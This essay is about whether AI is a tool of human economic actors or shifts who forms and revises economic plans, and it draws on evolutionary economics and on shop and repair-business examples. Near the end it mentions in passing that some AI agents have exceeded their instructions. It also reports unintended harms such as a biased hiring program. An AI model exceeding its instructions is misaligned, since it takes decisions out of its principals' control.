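# Whether AI is a tool of economic actors or changes who steers economic change

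## The question and the economics behind it

Economists usually treat a new technology as a tool that people use. A steam engine or a spreadsheet changes what a firm can do and how much it costs, but the firm's owners and managers still decide what to do. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence, fits this view less easily because it also makes decisions. Some writers argue that AI is still a tool like the steam engine, while others argue that it changes who or what makes decisions, and therefore how an economy develops. Much of the debate is within evolutionary economics, which studies economic change as a process of variation, selection and retention.

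Suppose a shop manager sets the price of a litre of milk. She checks how much was left unsold on Saturday and what the shop across the road charges, remembers that the pensioners who come in for milk also buy bread, and chooses 1.40. If the week goes badly, she tries another price. Then the owner buys her a forecasting program, which estimates that the shop will sell 120 litres a day at 1.40 and 140 litres at 1.30. She considers these estimates along with the bread sales, and still sets the price herself. Later the owner connects the program to electronic shelf labels, sets it to maximise the profit on dairy goods, and gives the manager other work. The program now tries out prices, records what sells and corrects its estimates overnight.

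The last arrangement is faster, but it would differ from the manager's even if the program changed the price only once a week, as she did. She compared the two or three prices that occurred to her, while the program can compare every price the owner allows. She also judged whether a bad week was due to the price or just to rain, and a statistical rule is now used for this. The owner's instruction covers only dairy profit, so bread is no longer considered, and nobody in the shop is in a position to notice the omission in an ordinary week. Setting a goal, forming plans, choosing among them, carrying them out and judging the results are separable jobs, and only the first is still done entirely by a person.

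The forecast alone moved much less than this. (A manager who always wrote down whatever price the forecast favoured would be hard to tell apart from the automatic labels, so buying a forecast doesn't guarantee that the decision stays where it was.)

### The two views

The *tool view* is the claim that AI changes the means people have, while human goals and plans still steer economic change. Someone who holds this view will say that the owner has delegated a decision to the program, which makes it on her behalf. She chose the goal, collects the profit, and can switch the program off. The *structural view* is the claim that AI changes who or what forms, selects or revises economic plans, whether or not AI has goals of its own. Someone who holds this view will point to the manager, who used to do most of this planning and now does none of it.

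Recent writing is divided on the question. *AI and the Economy* (2026) comes close to the tool view. It treats AI as a continuation of capitalism's evolution, which AI accelerates by expanding the productive capabilities of individuals, firms and institutions. But the same passage says that AI also affects decision-making and the creation of knowledge, which is where the opposing view would start. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) takes that view. Its central claim is that "the bearer of economic action is changing", as people, AI agents, robots and software protocols come to share the work of preparing, performing and checking economic acts. It also distinguishes using AI tools, as the shop with the forecast does, from delegating agency that matters economically, as the shop with the automatic labels does.

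The two views involve separate questions: whether an AI system is itself an agent, and whether its use rearranges agency among people, firms and machines. A "no" to the first leaves the second open. A market isn't an agent, for example, but a country that stops rationing bread and lets bakers sell it freely has changed who decides how much bread there will be. Likewise, it matters who works through a bureaucracy, even if the bureaucracy has no mind. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups AI models with markets and state bureaucracies, as artificial systems that process information and so make coordination possible on a large scale.

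*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* goes further, arguing that even AI that does what its users intend and seeks no power for itself can reduce people's options and their capacity for later action. In the shop, for example, there may be nobody left after two years of automatic labels who knows how to price milk. The owner's right to take the decision back will then be less useful to her, although the program has always obeyed her. Herrmann-Pillath (2018), in *The Case for a New Discipline*, went much further than the structural view requires by treating agency as spread across networks of very different kinds of entities, of which humans are only one.

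Where the two views conflict depends on what "steering" means in the tool view. If steering means only that people supply the goals and could take the decision back, the milk price is consistent with both views. If it means that people's own plans determine the course of events, the milk price is a small counterexample, and the question becomes how many others there are and whether they matter in aggregate. The first meaning is easier to defend, but it makes the tool view less informative, since the view would still be true of an economy in which people set a few broad targets and machines did the rest.

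### Variation, selection and retention

The dispute about control bears on evolutionary economics because, in evolutionary economists' account of how an economy changes course, it matters who tries things and who learns from them.

Hodgson's *Evolutionary Economics* (2019) describes evolutionary economists as studying how technology and institutions emerge and develop, rather than taking them as given. They share an interest in novelty, and they generally assume that complex phenomena are seldom designed and often arise from self-organisation and competitive selection. The work's summary dates the field's rise as a strong research theme to the years after 1980. A central work of that period is *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) by the American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and colleagues place it at the head of the modern tradition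 descending from Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist of innovation.

The basic unit in Nelson and Winter's theory is the *routine*, a firm's regular way of doing or deciding something, such as a hiring procedure or a rule of thumb for setting prices. Routines persist, and other firms can copy them. They work roughly like genes, carrying a firm's behaviour from one year to the next. A firm tends to leave its routines alone as long as it earns enough. If it doesn't, it starts to search for better ones, usually close to what it already does, or imitates a firm that is doing better. Firms with profitable routines expand and the others shrink, so the make-up of the industry changes even while most firms keep the same routines.

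In the milk example, a grocer who hates pouring milk away starts to cut its price by a third at six in the evening on the last day of sale. This is *variation*, the appearance of a new way of doing things. She wastes less, earns a little more and opens a second shop, and an assistant who leaves for a rival takes the habit along. This is *selection*, in which some ways of doing things spread at the expense of others. *Retention* happens when a chain writes the evening discount into its staff handbook, and new employees learn it without ever hearing about the grocer.

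Suppose that shops with the evening discount have a tenth of all milk sales and grow by 6 percent a year, while the rest grow by 2 percent. The ratio of the first group's sales to the second's then rises by about 4 percent a year, and after twenty years the discount shops' share has gone from 10 percent to about 19 percent. Growth alone therefore spreads a routine slowly, even when the advantage is large, and a routine that spreads through an industry in a few years has probably done so because people copied it.

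The grocer meant to waste less milk, and no one in the story meant to change how an industry prices perishable food. This gap between what people intend and what results has long troubled evolutionary economists. *On the role of intentionality in evolutionary economic change* (Muñoz-Pérez, Encinar-del-Pozo and Cañibano-Sanchez) calls the relation between purposeful action and the "blindness" of evolution paradoxical, and concludes that economic evolution is at least not completely blind. *Intentionality and complexity* (Muñoz, 2022) argues more cautiously that human intentions, which work through people's plans of action, modify the generation, selection and diffusion of novelty without superseding them. The view that AI is a tool of economic actors depends on something like this being true, because AI could hardly leave human purposes steering economic change if they had never steered it.

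### Explanation by optimal choice

The usual textbook explanation of the milk price is different. The shop knows how much it would sell at every price, say 400 − 200*p* litres a day at a price of *p*, and that a litre costs it 0.80. It chooses the price that maximises its profit, (*p* − 0.80)(400 − 200*p*). That price is 1.40, at which it sells 120 litres and makes a profit of 72 a day. A program, a manager alone and a manager with a forecast would all arrive at 1.40 if they did the calculation correctly, so AI can enter this explanation only as a lower cost or a better estimate of demand.

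This is why the question of tool or structure hardly comes up in the simplest form of that framework, though economists have many richer models that include learning and poorly informed owners. The alternatives and the goal are given from the start, so a better tool brings the shop closer to an answer that already exists. The evolutionary account doesn't start with a list of alternatives. A manager who tries 1.30 and 1.45 and stops because the result satisfies her will end up with a different price than a program that tries forty, and what each has learned will shape what it tries next year. The explanation then has to include who searches, how widely, and who decides when to stop.

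Milton Friedman defended the assumption of optimal choice in 1953 by arguing that competition weeds out firms that fail to maximise profit, so economists may treat the survivors as if they had calculated how to maximise it. This argument has some force when conditions are stable. But competition can only favour the best of the routines that firms have tried, and when costs, products and rivals keep changing, firms may have survived because of conditions that no longer exist.

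*From Firms to Computation* (2025) finds much the same divide in writing on AI. It says that Daron Acemoglu, one of the best-known economists of automation, has treated AI mainly as a factor of production that replaces workers in some tasks, makes them more productive in others, and creates new tasks. It contrasts this with an approach that treats AI systems as behaving like agents in their own right. Acemoglu's categories work very well for questions about wages and employment. They work less well for the manager's unofficial habit of noticing the bread, which nobody had listed as a task.

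### Narrow AI, general AI and AI agents

The tool view is often a claim about *narrow AI*, which is built for one task or a limited range of tasks, such as playing chess or forecasting milk sales. *General AI* could do any intellectual task a person can. Narrowness is part of what makes the tool view plausible. If a system does one task, a person must have chosen that task and must then fit the result into a larger plan.

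An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues an assigned goal over many steps by acting through software or other tools. An agent that works for hours on an assignment has to divide it into tasks, choose what to do first, notice when something has failed and try another way. Whoever assigned the goal did not write the list of tasks and may never see it. Some economists still class ChatGPT as narrow, alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, because, in their view, such systems lack the human ability to adapt and generalise to new goals and contexts. That view was at least arguable for a program that answers one question at a time, but it is harder to maintain for an agent.

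*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a theoretical paper from late 2026 on the evolution of AI systems, discloses that two language models, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, did much of the work on it. They checked and extended the formal model, constructed examples, derived several of the mathematical results, searched the literature, prepared drafts and checked each other's results. According to the disclosure, the idea and the framework came only from the human authors, who also reviewed and edited the drafts. This is one self-reported case, and it hardly shows that the models could do every intellectual task a person can. But "a limited range of tasks" doesn't describe this work well. It would be safer to call the models "not general" than "narrow", and that description supports fewer conclusions about who is in charge.

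The word "agent" can mislead in the other direction. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) distinguishes *agentic* systems, which are inspired by agency and often only semi-autonomous, from *agential* ones, which are fully autonomous and produce themselves. Agents built on language models are agentic, and so far only living things are agential. In this usage, calling a program an AI agent describes how it works but does not establish whether it has purposes.

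### How evolutionary economists took up AI

Evolutionary economists seem to have taken up these questions late, although the questions fall within their field. The Journal of Evolutionary Economics, whose stated concerns are economies out of equilibrium and the role of innovation and new technologies in economic dynamics, published a special issue on AI with an editorial that appeared in 2024. The editors chose three of 14 submissions. One paper models how better prediction changes the search for discoveries, another models how robots affect growth and the incomes of low-skilled workers, and the third examines venture capital for AI start-ups.

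Grilli, Mariotti and Marzano's editorial, *Artificial Intelligence and Shapeshifting Capitalism*, counted what economists had written about AI. Between 1980 and 2023, only about 2,300 papers in economics and finance referred to it, compared with about 8,700 in business and management, though the editorial warns that the two fields differ in size. Twenty leading economics journals had published 86 papers that dealt substantially with AI. More than a third of these used AI as a research method but did not study it. Papers on jobs made up a fifth of the 86 and drew over half of the citations. Only two papers examined how AI-based innovation comes about.

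Grilli and colleagues get close to the present question in two places. They ask how the spread of AI will modify organisations' routines, and whether delegating more and more to learning machines will dry up some sources of new ideas. They also discuss "anticipatory shipping", a business model in which Amazon would use predictions to send customers goods before they had ordered them, and customers would return what they didn't want. They say the predictions are not good enough yet. If they became good enough, the customer would keep her tastes and her right of refusal, but the initial selection of goods would no longer be hers. This is a small example of the structural view, and it doesn't require the software to have any wants of its own.

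The journal has not followed this up directly. RePEc, a bibliographic database of economics, lists later papers in the journal on patterns in management research about AI, automation and employment in developing countries, ties between American universities and industry in AI research, and technological catch-up in language processing. An August 2026 paper measures organisational routines in the photovoltaic industry. No title up to December 2026 mentions the question of whether AI is a tool or a structure, although papers may discuss it without mentioning it in their titles.

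Outside the journal, the question is put more plainly and is usually about AI itself. *AI is not a Tool* (van Biezen, 2025) examines the philosophical assumptions behind the belief that AI systems remain passive instruments entirely under human control, with a focus on the future of work. The closest match to the economic question is an Oman Observer column, *When capitalism meets artificial intelligence*, subtitled "Tool or agent?" The columnist's companion objects that AI owns no company and draws no salary. The columnist answers that every day it approves loans, rejects insurance claims, predicts stock movements and negotiates prices, and the companion asks whether it is still just a tool. These examples differ more than the conversation suggests. A trader who receives a stock prediction still decides whether to buy, but when AI approves a loan, it makes a decision that somebody at the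 bank used to make.

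## How human goals and plans drive economic change

The tool view assumes that human goals and plans steer economic change, so it needs an account of how they do so. Félix-Fernando Muñoz and María-Isabel Encinar, economists at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, offer one that they call the action plan approach. It addresses the gap between what people intend and what results, which they call a "dramatic tension" in *Action Plans and Socio-Economic Evolutionary Change* (2007).

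An *action plan* is an ordered set of actions together with the goals they are meant to achieve. *Making Sense of Economic Change* (Muñoz, 2026), a short book on evolutionary economics, gives the example of a person who wants to fly from Los Angeles to Madrid. The traveller books and pays today to secure a seat, which is an intermediate goal, and boards the plane tomorrow to reach the final goal of being in Madrid. The example also shows that plans depend on other plans, since the traveller can't reach Madrid unless the airline carries out its own.

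*Intentionality and the emergence of complexity* (Muñoz and Encinar, 2014) treats goals and means as things that people may have to come up with themselves, whereas the textbook explanation of the milk price takes both as given.

### One entrepreneur's plan

Suppose that Marta repairs washing machines for a manufacturer and is thinking of leaving. She begins by interpreting her situation through what Muñoz calls a personal ensemble, which consists mainly of a person's beliefs, values and attitudes. He takes the idea from the Spanish economist Rafael Rubio de Urquía. Marta believes that people in her town scrap broken machines because nobody nearby will repair them, and she would accept a lower income to have no boss. A colleague with different beliefs could look at the same town and see only people who want new machines.

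From this she forms possible plans. She could rent a workshop in the town, or stay with her employer and ask for a better-paid territory. Either plan would mostly reuse familiar routines. She would order parts and write invoices the way her employer does, because routines that already work leave her attention free for whatever is new. She chooses the workshop without comparing every business she might start, asking only whether this one would pay enough. At 60 repairs a month, with 45 euros left from each after parts and travel, she would have 2,000 euros a month to live on after paying 700 in rent.

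Marta then acts, while everybody else is acting too. In the month she opens, an appliance chain whose managers have never heard of her starts taking away customers' old machines for free when it delivers new ones. She gets 40 repairs and is left with 1,100.

Marta compares this with the 2,000 she expected and has to decide what went wrong. Her price may be too high, the chain's offer may have taken her customers, or she may have been mistaken from the start about why people scrap machines. Forty repairs could result from any of these. Muñoz refers here to the Duhem–Quine thesis from the philosophy of science, which holds that a failed prediction shows that at least one of a set of assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Marta guesses that people have trouble getting their washing machines to her workshop, so she buys a used van and starts collecting them. Repairs rise to 55 a month, and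 although the van cuts what she keeps from each repair to 38 euros, she now has 1,390.

Muñoz also writes the cycle as a formal sequence. In simplified notation, an agent in situation *s*, in an economy in state *S*, interprets both by way of an ensemble *E*, forms a bundle of plans *B*, selects one plan *p* from the bundle and carries out actions *a*:

(*s*, *S*) → *E* → *B* → *p* → *a*

The next state of the economy then depends on what all *n* agents have done:

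*S*(t+1) = *F*(*S*(t), *a*₁(t), *a*₂(t), …, *a*ₙ(t))

Marta chooses only one of the *a*'s and other people choose the rest, so even a very careful plan doesn't give her control over the result. Novelty can enter this sequence either when an agent's ensemble changes, so that she thinks of plans that would not have occurred to her before, or when the actions combine, through *F*, into something that none of the agents had in mind.

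### Better means and new goals

The van gave Marta a better way to reach a goal she already had. By the following spring, it has begun to bother her that she often throws out machines that need a ten-euro part, because the labour would cost more than the owner will pay. She starts evening courses that teach customers to do simple repairs themselves. Her own repairs fall to 45 a month and the courses bring in 200 euros. She thinks starting the courses was a good decision, although she is left with 1,210 euros, 180 less than before.

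Muñoz calls this kind of change an *ethical novelty*, meaning that new goals appear in someone's plans or existing goals change rank. A rough way to identify one is to judge the change by the old goal. Given Marta's wish for an adequate income, the van is an improvement and the courses are a mistake, so an adviser who knew only that goal could have recommended the van but not the courses.

Under the definition, a change of goals can be "ethical" without being admirable. Muñoz's examples are mostly ones that readers will approve of, such as fair-trade shopping and firms that commit to sustainability, but a firm that decides to put market share above profit has reordered its goals too. He also mentions greenwashing, in which a firm advertises a new goal but keeps the old one. An outsider could suspect Marta of something similar, since courses are a fairly good way to advertise a workshop.

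Goals can be distinguished from means, though the difference may often be a matter of degree. Some economists would deny that Marta's new goal is anything new to explain. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists do better to treat tastes as stable and to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. On their approach, Marta always disliked waste, and only learned at the workshop how much of it there was. An economist can always find an older, more general goal that makes a new one look like a means. But nobody could have predicted from a goal as general as "to do something worthwhile" that she would teach courses, while "earn 2,000 a month" predicted the van quite well.

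New goals also depend on what a person can already do. Cañibano and Encinar describe constant feedback between intentions and capabilities, and use the term "innovative intentionality" for the intention to transform which actions people can take. Marta could hardly have planned to teach before she had a workshop. By teaching, she may learn which machines no amateur could open, and get the idea of complaining to the manufacturers.

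### An ecology of plans

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek defined economic equilibrium in 1937 as a state in which people's plans are compatible. In his example, brickmakers and plumbers produce materials for a certain number of houses while other people save up to buy houses. If they are all preparing for the same number, they can carry out their plans. If the producers are preparing for 1,000 houses and the savings will pay for only 700, some of them will be unable to carry out their plans, even if each plan was sensible on its own.

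Muñoz separates this kind of failure from that of a plan that could never have worked, such as a ferry service on a river that dries up every June. He also draws a standard of efficiency from it. An action is efficient if it achieves the goals its plan projected, and an economy is efficient to the extent that its members achieve the goals they pursue. By this standard, an economy can serve some people's plans well while blocking those of others, as when people willing to work at the going wage can't find jobs.

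People's plans could be fully compatible only in an idealized case, if at all. Richard Wagner, an American economist, described the macroeconomy in 2012 as an *ecology of plans*, in which people keep starting, changing and abandoning plans that never fit together perfectly. The overall result depends on how the plans affect one another, so nobody could work it out by adding them up. Governments are part of this ecology too. If Marta's town offers to pay half of every repair bill, that is one more plan among the others. Repairers may respond by raising their prices, the appliance chain may open a repair counter, and Marta's landlord may notice that the workshop is doing well.

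The picture helps explain how Marta's courses spread. Two repairers in neighbouring towns hear of them and start their own, one because she needs the fees and the other because his students tend to buy tools from him. Their trade association then recommends courses in its guide for new members. This process includes variation, selection and retention, and every step is somebody's deliberate act. Marta started her courses because she dislikes waste, but the practice spread because it happened to suit other people's goals.

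### Purposeful people in an undirected process

This would not surprise Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen, the best-known defenders of *generalised Darwinism*. On this view, Darwin's principles of variation, selection and inheritance apply far beyond biology, to any population whose members differ, compete for scarce resources and pass on some of their features. Firms, with their routines, are such a population.

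Their argument accepts that people foresee, imitate and design, and treats these as some of the ways in which variation and selection come about in an economy. But a Darwinian explanation also has to account for people's intentions. Marta's dislike of waste has causes, perhaps in her upbringing and certainly in what she saw at the workshop, and these need explaining as much as the courses do. Her success depends on her planning, but also on conditions that she doesn't control and that other planners are changing at the same time, so nobody sets the direction of the process as a whole.

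Douglass North, the American economic historian, took nearly the opposite position. Deeshaa's *Douglass North on “Understanding the Process of Economic Change”* (2005) reproduces a passage in which he calls economic change "for the most part a deliberate process". He argues that people choose one course over another because of what they expect to follow from it, while natural selection involves no beliefs about consequences. This is a real difference from biology, but it applies only to the selection that people carry out. The managers of the appliance chain chose free removal because they expected it to increase sales. If Marta also lost customers as a result, nobody had chosen that outcome.

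Part of the disagreement comes from the word "blind". In one common sense, a trial is blind if whoever makes it doesn't know beforehand whether it will succeed. Suppose the firms in an industry make 100 changes a year. If they made them at random, 2 would succeed, but because they think first, 10 do. Nobody knew which 90 would fail, so the changes are blind in this sense, and the shape of the industry depends heavily on which ones survive. But thinking first has produced five times as many successes, which makes the industry very different from one in which people act at random.

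Each side has conceded much of what the other's argument needs. Muñoz-Pérez and colleagues accept that not every change in a society results from purposeful action. In *Intentionality and technological and institutional change*, Muñoz, Encinar and Fernández-de-Pinedo (2014) even describe how a strategy for development can end in underdevelopment. The old ways of doing things break down, the new ones produce too little variety for evolution to act on, and people are stuck in what the three economists call a "techno-institutional trap".

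Hodgson and Knudsen acknowledge the limits of their approach in the title of a 2006 article, *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism, and Why Generalized Darwinism Is Not Enough*. The general principles can't by themselves explain why a particular industry developed as it did. An economist also has to know how the people in it think and what rules and technologies they work with, which is roughly what an account of action plans supplies.

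In *From Rational Choice to Reflexivity*, the philosopher Alex Rosenberg (2014) argues that Amartya Sen, Keynes, Hayek and George Soros, all critics of mainstream economics, either rely on a Darwinian view of human affairs or need one. If he is right, the action plan approach is partly Darwinian too, because Muñoz draws on Hayek for the compatibility of plans and on Soros for how people revise them in light of results.

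A generalised Darwinist might still resist Muñoz's claim that the order emerging from people's interaction takes its direction from the content of their intentions. Whether this is true depends on what "direction" means. Morning traffic runs towards the city centre because drivers want to get to work there, so their intentions explain the pattern of the traffic jam, although none of them intends it. Hodgson and Knudsen need not disagree if Muñoz means only that economic patterns reflect what people were trying to do. But if he means that the economy moves towards what people want, his own work on the development trap is evidence against him.

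### Changing how selection works

Marta and her imitators take the selection process as given, but other people try to change it. Snower (2026), in *Beyond Optimization and Blind Selection*, calls economic evolution *reflexive* once agents can represent the evolutionary processes they take part in and deliberately alter how these work. They may create new possibilities, change the conditions under which these compete, or organise how practices pass from one user to another. Sometimes they can also revise the criteria and mechanisms of selection, which Snower calls *meta-selection*.

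Suppose a regional government has always bought the cheapest washing machines for its hospitals. If it taxes scrap metal, it changes the conditions of competition, but the manufacturer with the lowest price still wins the order. If it decides to compare what the machines will cost over ten years, it changes the criterion for winning. A 400-euro machine that lasts five years costs 800 euros over the decade, while a 600-euro machine that needs one 100-euro repair costs 700. A different manufacturer gets the contract even though the offers are the same. Other manufacturers will presumably start to design for the new criterion.

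According to Snower, such guidance changes how likely each possible economic path is but does not determine which one the economy takes. Suppose cheap, short-lived machines had a 60 percent chance of dominating the market in twenty years, repairable ones had a 25 percent chance, and alternatives such as renting had the rest. The new purchasing rule changes the first two figures to 45 and 40. This is a large effect, but short-lived machines are still the most likely outcome, and if they dominate, most observers will conclude that the rule failed. An economy runs only once, so a shift in the odds is hard to detect unless many regions try different rules and someone compares the results.

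A generalised Darwinist can reply that purchasing rules are just more variants. Governments try some, copy others and drop the rest, and nobody oversees that process either. The reply seems right, but it barely weakens Snower's argument, which presents intentional and evolutionary explanations as complementary. Darwinian accounts can also include reflexive agents. Davis (2016), in *Hodgson, Cumulative Causation, and Reflexive Economic Agents*, derives such agents from Hodgson's own interpretation of Thorstein Veblen, an early American advocate of evolutionary economics.

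### What people have to lose

Hardly anyone in this debate believes that people have ever controlled where the economy as a whole was going. If they never did, AI can't take that control away from them, which rules out one popular way of stating the structural view. A defender of the tool view also can't promise that people will keep it.

Nobody controls an economy, but people still have some control to lose. A shop owner controls her opening hours, and a central bank controls its own interest rate. If Snower is right, people can also influence how likely an economy is to take one path rather than another, and that influence can shrink. He regards people's effective agency as partly a product of the evolutionary process, so the process could presumably reduce it as well.

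Marta's workshop began as her plan, and in the economy described so far, the trials that selection works on come largely from people's plans. When the results disappointed her, she decided what the failure meant and whether to change her means or her goals. The claim that AI leaves people in charge must therefore be about where plans come from and who can revise them. People, organisations and machines can divide up the work of setting goals, forming plans, choosing among them, carrying them out, and judging and revising them in many ways, and *agency structure* here means that division. The two views disagree about whether AI leaves the parts of this structure that steer economic change with people or moves some of them elsewhere.

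The parts also depend on each other. If a program had run Marta's workshop from the start, with a goal of 2,000 euros a month, it would have detected the shortfall and might have found the van sooner than she did. But that goal would have given it no basis for proposing the courses, which lower the only figure it was set to raise. Marta could still have thought of them, because she would still have set the goal. But she came to care about scrapped machines by handling them every day. An owner who keeps the right to set goals but no longer deals with the work or its results may have fewer occasions to want anything different. This is a conjecture, and the effect could be the opposite if the program left her more time to talk to her customers.

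### Whether novelty needs intention

Muñoz remarks that intentionality is a sufficient but not a necessary condition for new properties to emerge in complex systems. So even if AI systems have no intentions, defenders of the tool view cannot conclude from this alone that all economic novelty will continue to come from people.

"Sufficient" looks too strong. It would mean that something new emerges wherever people act on intentions, and Muñoz's own case of fully compatible plans is a counterexample. Everyone in it acts on purpose, every plan works, and nobody has a reason to change anything. He may mean that *changed* intentions are sufficient, which would fit the context, a discussion of revised plans. But a new plan can also leave the economy much as it was, as it would if Marta announced her courses and nobody came.

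"Not necessary" holds up better, though it fits badly with the book's conclusion that intentionality is always at the root of the orders that emerge from human interaction. Both can be true if "not necessary" refers to an intention to bring a novelty about, and the conclusion refers to an intention somewhere in the novelty's history, which is a much weaker requirement. For example, a shopkeeper who misprints a price tag may discover that the lower price brings in more money. Nobody intended the new price, but she was running a shop for reasons of her own when she made the mistake. Markets might even favour profitable behaviour that firms had hit on purely by chance, as the American economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950.

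A pricing program could therefore find a pattern of discounts that no person had thought of, whether or not the program has intentions. A defender of the tool view can answer that somebody installed the program for a purpose, so whatever it finds originates in a human intention. That is true, as it is of the misprinted price tag, but it only identifies who started the process. The shopkeeper also noticed what her mistake had done and decided to keep the new price. It is an open question whether any person notices the program's discounts or decides to keep them.

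## The argument that AI is only a tool

A pricing program can find discounts that no person had thought of, and its owner may still call it her tool. Whether she is right depends on both what the program does and what "tool" means.

Here a *tool* means something that a person uses for her own purposes and that has no purpose of its own. A thing is therefore a tool only in relation to a user. A stone on a beach, for example, becomes a tool only when someone picks it up to crack a nut.

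A hammer clearly fits this definition. So does a thermostat, even though it measures the temperature and switches on the boiler while everybody is asleep, because somebody chose 20 degrees and the thermostat has no interest in a warm room. It still matters whose tool it is. If a landlord sets the thermostat to 17 degrees and locks the cover, it serves his purpose, even if his tenants are cold.

A guide dog helps its owner get to the shops, but it isn't only a tool, because it also wants food, rest and the company of other dogs. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to cross the road when a car is coming, and refusing then serves the owner better than obeying. So obedience is a poor test of whether something serves a person's purpose.

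A hired broker also has purposes of her own, which can conflict with the client's. If she earns 10 euros on every trade, she has a reason to recommend a fifth trade this month when four would be enough. The client has delegated a decision to her, just as the shop owner delegated the milk price to a program, so we can't tell from delegation alone whether the recipient is a tool.

A company is the hardest case. A plumber who sets up a company to limit his liability uses it much as he uses his van. But a listed company may have 50,000 shareholders, who want different things and mostly don't know what it is doing. It owns property, borrows money and outlives its founders. It has no mind, so it arguably has no purpose of its own, yet it is hard to name the person who uses it. Something can therefore lack purposes without anyone in particular directing it.

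With this definition, the argument that AI is only a tool runs as follows:

1. AI systems have no goals of their own.
2. Something with no goals of its own can only serve the goals of the people who make or use it.
3. So human goals still steer the economy.

### Whether AI systems have goals of their own

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, defends the first premise against the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari had said on *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and that it could take power away from people. Margaryan replies that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity. Roughly, it plans ahead, commits to a course of action, monitors and corrects what it does, and examines its own aims. She writes that machines currently can't do this.

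She asserts this more than she argues for it, and part of it is no longer clearly true. An AI agent that divides an assignment into tasks and retries the ones that fail is doing something very like planning and self-correction. Self-examination is harder to find. A language model can write a good paragraph on whether a shop ought to sell milk at all, but the paragraph is weak evidence that the model has adopted or given up any aim.

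Harari and Margaryan are also partly making different claims, and both could be right. He said that AI can decide and invent by itself, which the milk program does in a small way. She denies that AI has the purposes and self-awareness of a person.

Margaryan cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build AI systems as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency. This may be good advice, but it can't support the premise that AI is only a tool, because nobody would need to recommend building AI as a tool if it could never be anything else.

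Popa makes a stronger case in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* by conceding that some AI systems have agency in a minimal sense. This requires only that a system is distinct from its surroundings, acts in them by itself, and does so according to a goal or norm. Animals have this kind of agency too, but their goals, survival and reproduction, come from their biology, while an AI system's goals come from people who wanted to solve some problem.

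Her example is software that monitors a user's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the user's risk of self-harm, because its designers wanted people to seek help and preferred a false alarm to a missed case. Somebody who looked only at how the software works couldn't explain why it errs in this direction.

One objection is that newer systems set their own goals. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, a theoretical paper by Haidemariam from January 2026, claims that agentic AI forms, maintains and revises its goals, whereas earlier AI carried out tasks that others specified. The paper proposes an equation for how a system maintains its goals and some indicators for measuring this. These would help researchers look for such systems, but they don't show that today's agents set their own goals.

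Popa replies that the goals a system sets for itself are subgoals. Suppose an agent is assigned to reduce a shop's milk waste. It may adopt the subgoal of finding a supplier with smaller crates, then drop it when the crates turn out to cost too much. The owner's goal explains both decisions, even though she never thought about crates.

The reply works well when the assigned goal is precise. Suppose instead that the owner types "make the dairy section better". One agent may pursue cheaper milk and another organic yoghurt, and both fit her words equally well. The goal is still hers in that she typed it, but most of its content came from elsewhere, mainly the agent's training.

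The origin of a goal is also an unreliable guide to whose goal it is. A farmer's daughter may want to run the farm only because of her upbringing, but the wish is still hers. Presumably this is because she could come to reject it. Whether an AI system could reject its goals depends on what makes something an economic agent. It also isn't always clear where an AI system's goals come from. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, but they only find out afterwards what behaviour results, and some agents have exceeded their instructions.

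The first premise is therefore plausible if "goals of their own" means goals that matter to the system itself, but less plausible if the premise means that people have given an AI system every goal it pursues.

### Side effects that nobody chose

The second premise is appealing because a program has no commission to draw it away from its user's purpose, the way a broker's commission may lead her to neglect her client. Popa argues similarly that when an AI system does harm, people should hold its designers responsible, and perhaps whoever approved its use, because the system had no aims of its own.

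But a system can also do things that serve nobody's aims. In 2018, the press reported that a recruitment program at Amazon had learned to prefer men for technical jobs because it had trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, mentions the case to show that AI often fails to remove human bias in practice. The case is also a counterexample to the second premise as stated, because nobody at Amazon had chosen this preference, as far as anyone knows, and it did not help the company hire the best engineers.

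Popa discusses a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a toy robot learns to entertain a child by running around the flat and then runs into the child. In her view, the robot followed its goal but broke another norm, safety, which its designers should have considered, and they can now correct the design. A defender of the premise could add that every tool has side effects, and that a hammer is still a tool even though it can injure its user.

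This is a good reason to go on calling the robot a tool, but it weakens the premise. The premise was that AI can only serve people's goals, and now it is that AI has no other goals to serve but may do other things by accident. If the accidents are large or frequent enough, they could shape events more than anybody's goals do. Designers can also correct only what somebody notices. A parent will notice a collision with a child, but a shop owner may never notice that her program has left bread out of its calculation.

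The phrase "make or use" raises a further problem, because makers and users can want different things. A shopping assistant may serve the retailer who runs it better than the customer, as the locked thermostat served the landlord. It would still be somebody's tool, but the customer would have less influence over what she buys. Margaryan touches on this when she cites the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who says that the agency that seems to pass to machines really passes to the people who design and control them. If he is right, AI can move agency from some people to others without having any itself.

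### From serving someone to steering the whole

Human goals might not steer the economy even if every AI system served some person's goal perfectly. Suppose a small dairy sells 20 litres a day in each of 100 shops and needs to sell 1,500 litres a day to stay in business. Thirty of the owners install programs to maximise their profit on dairy products, and each program drops the small dairy because a bigger brand earns the shop a few cents more per litre. The dairy's sales fall to 1,400 litres and it closes, so the other 70 shops lose it too. Every program did what its owner asked, but no owner was trying to close the dairy, and some might have paid to prevent it.

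A defender of the tool view can answer that thirty human managers could have closed the dairy in the same way. This is true, and it fits the picture of an economy as an ecology of plans. But a defender who gives this answer gives up the strong reading of the conclusion, that human goals steer the economy as a whole.

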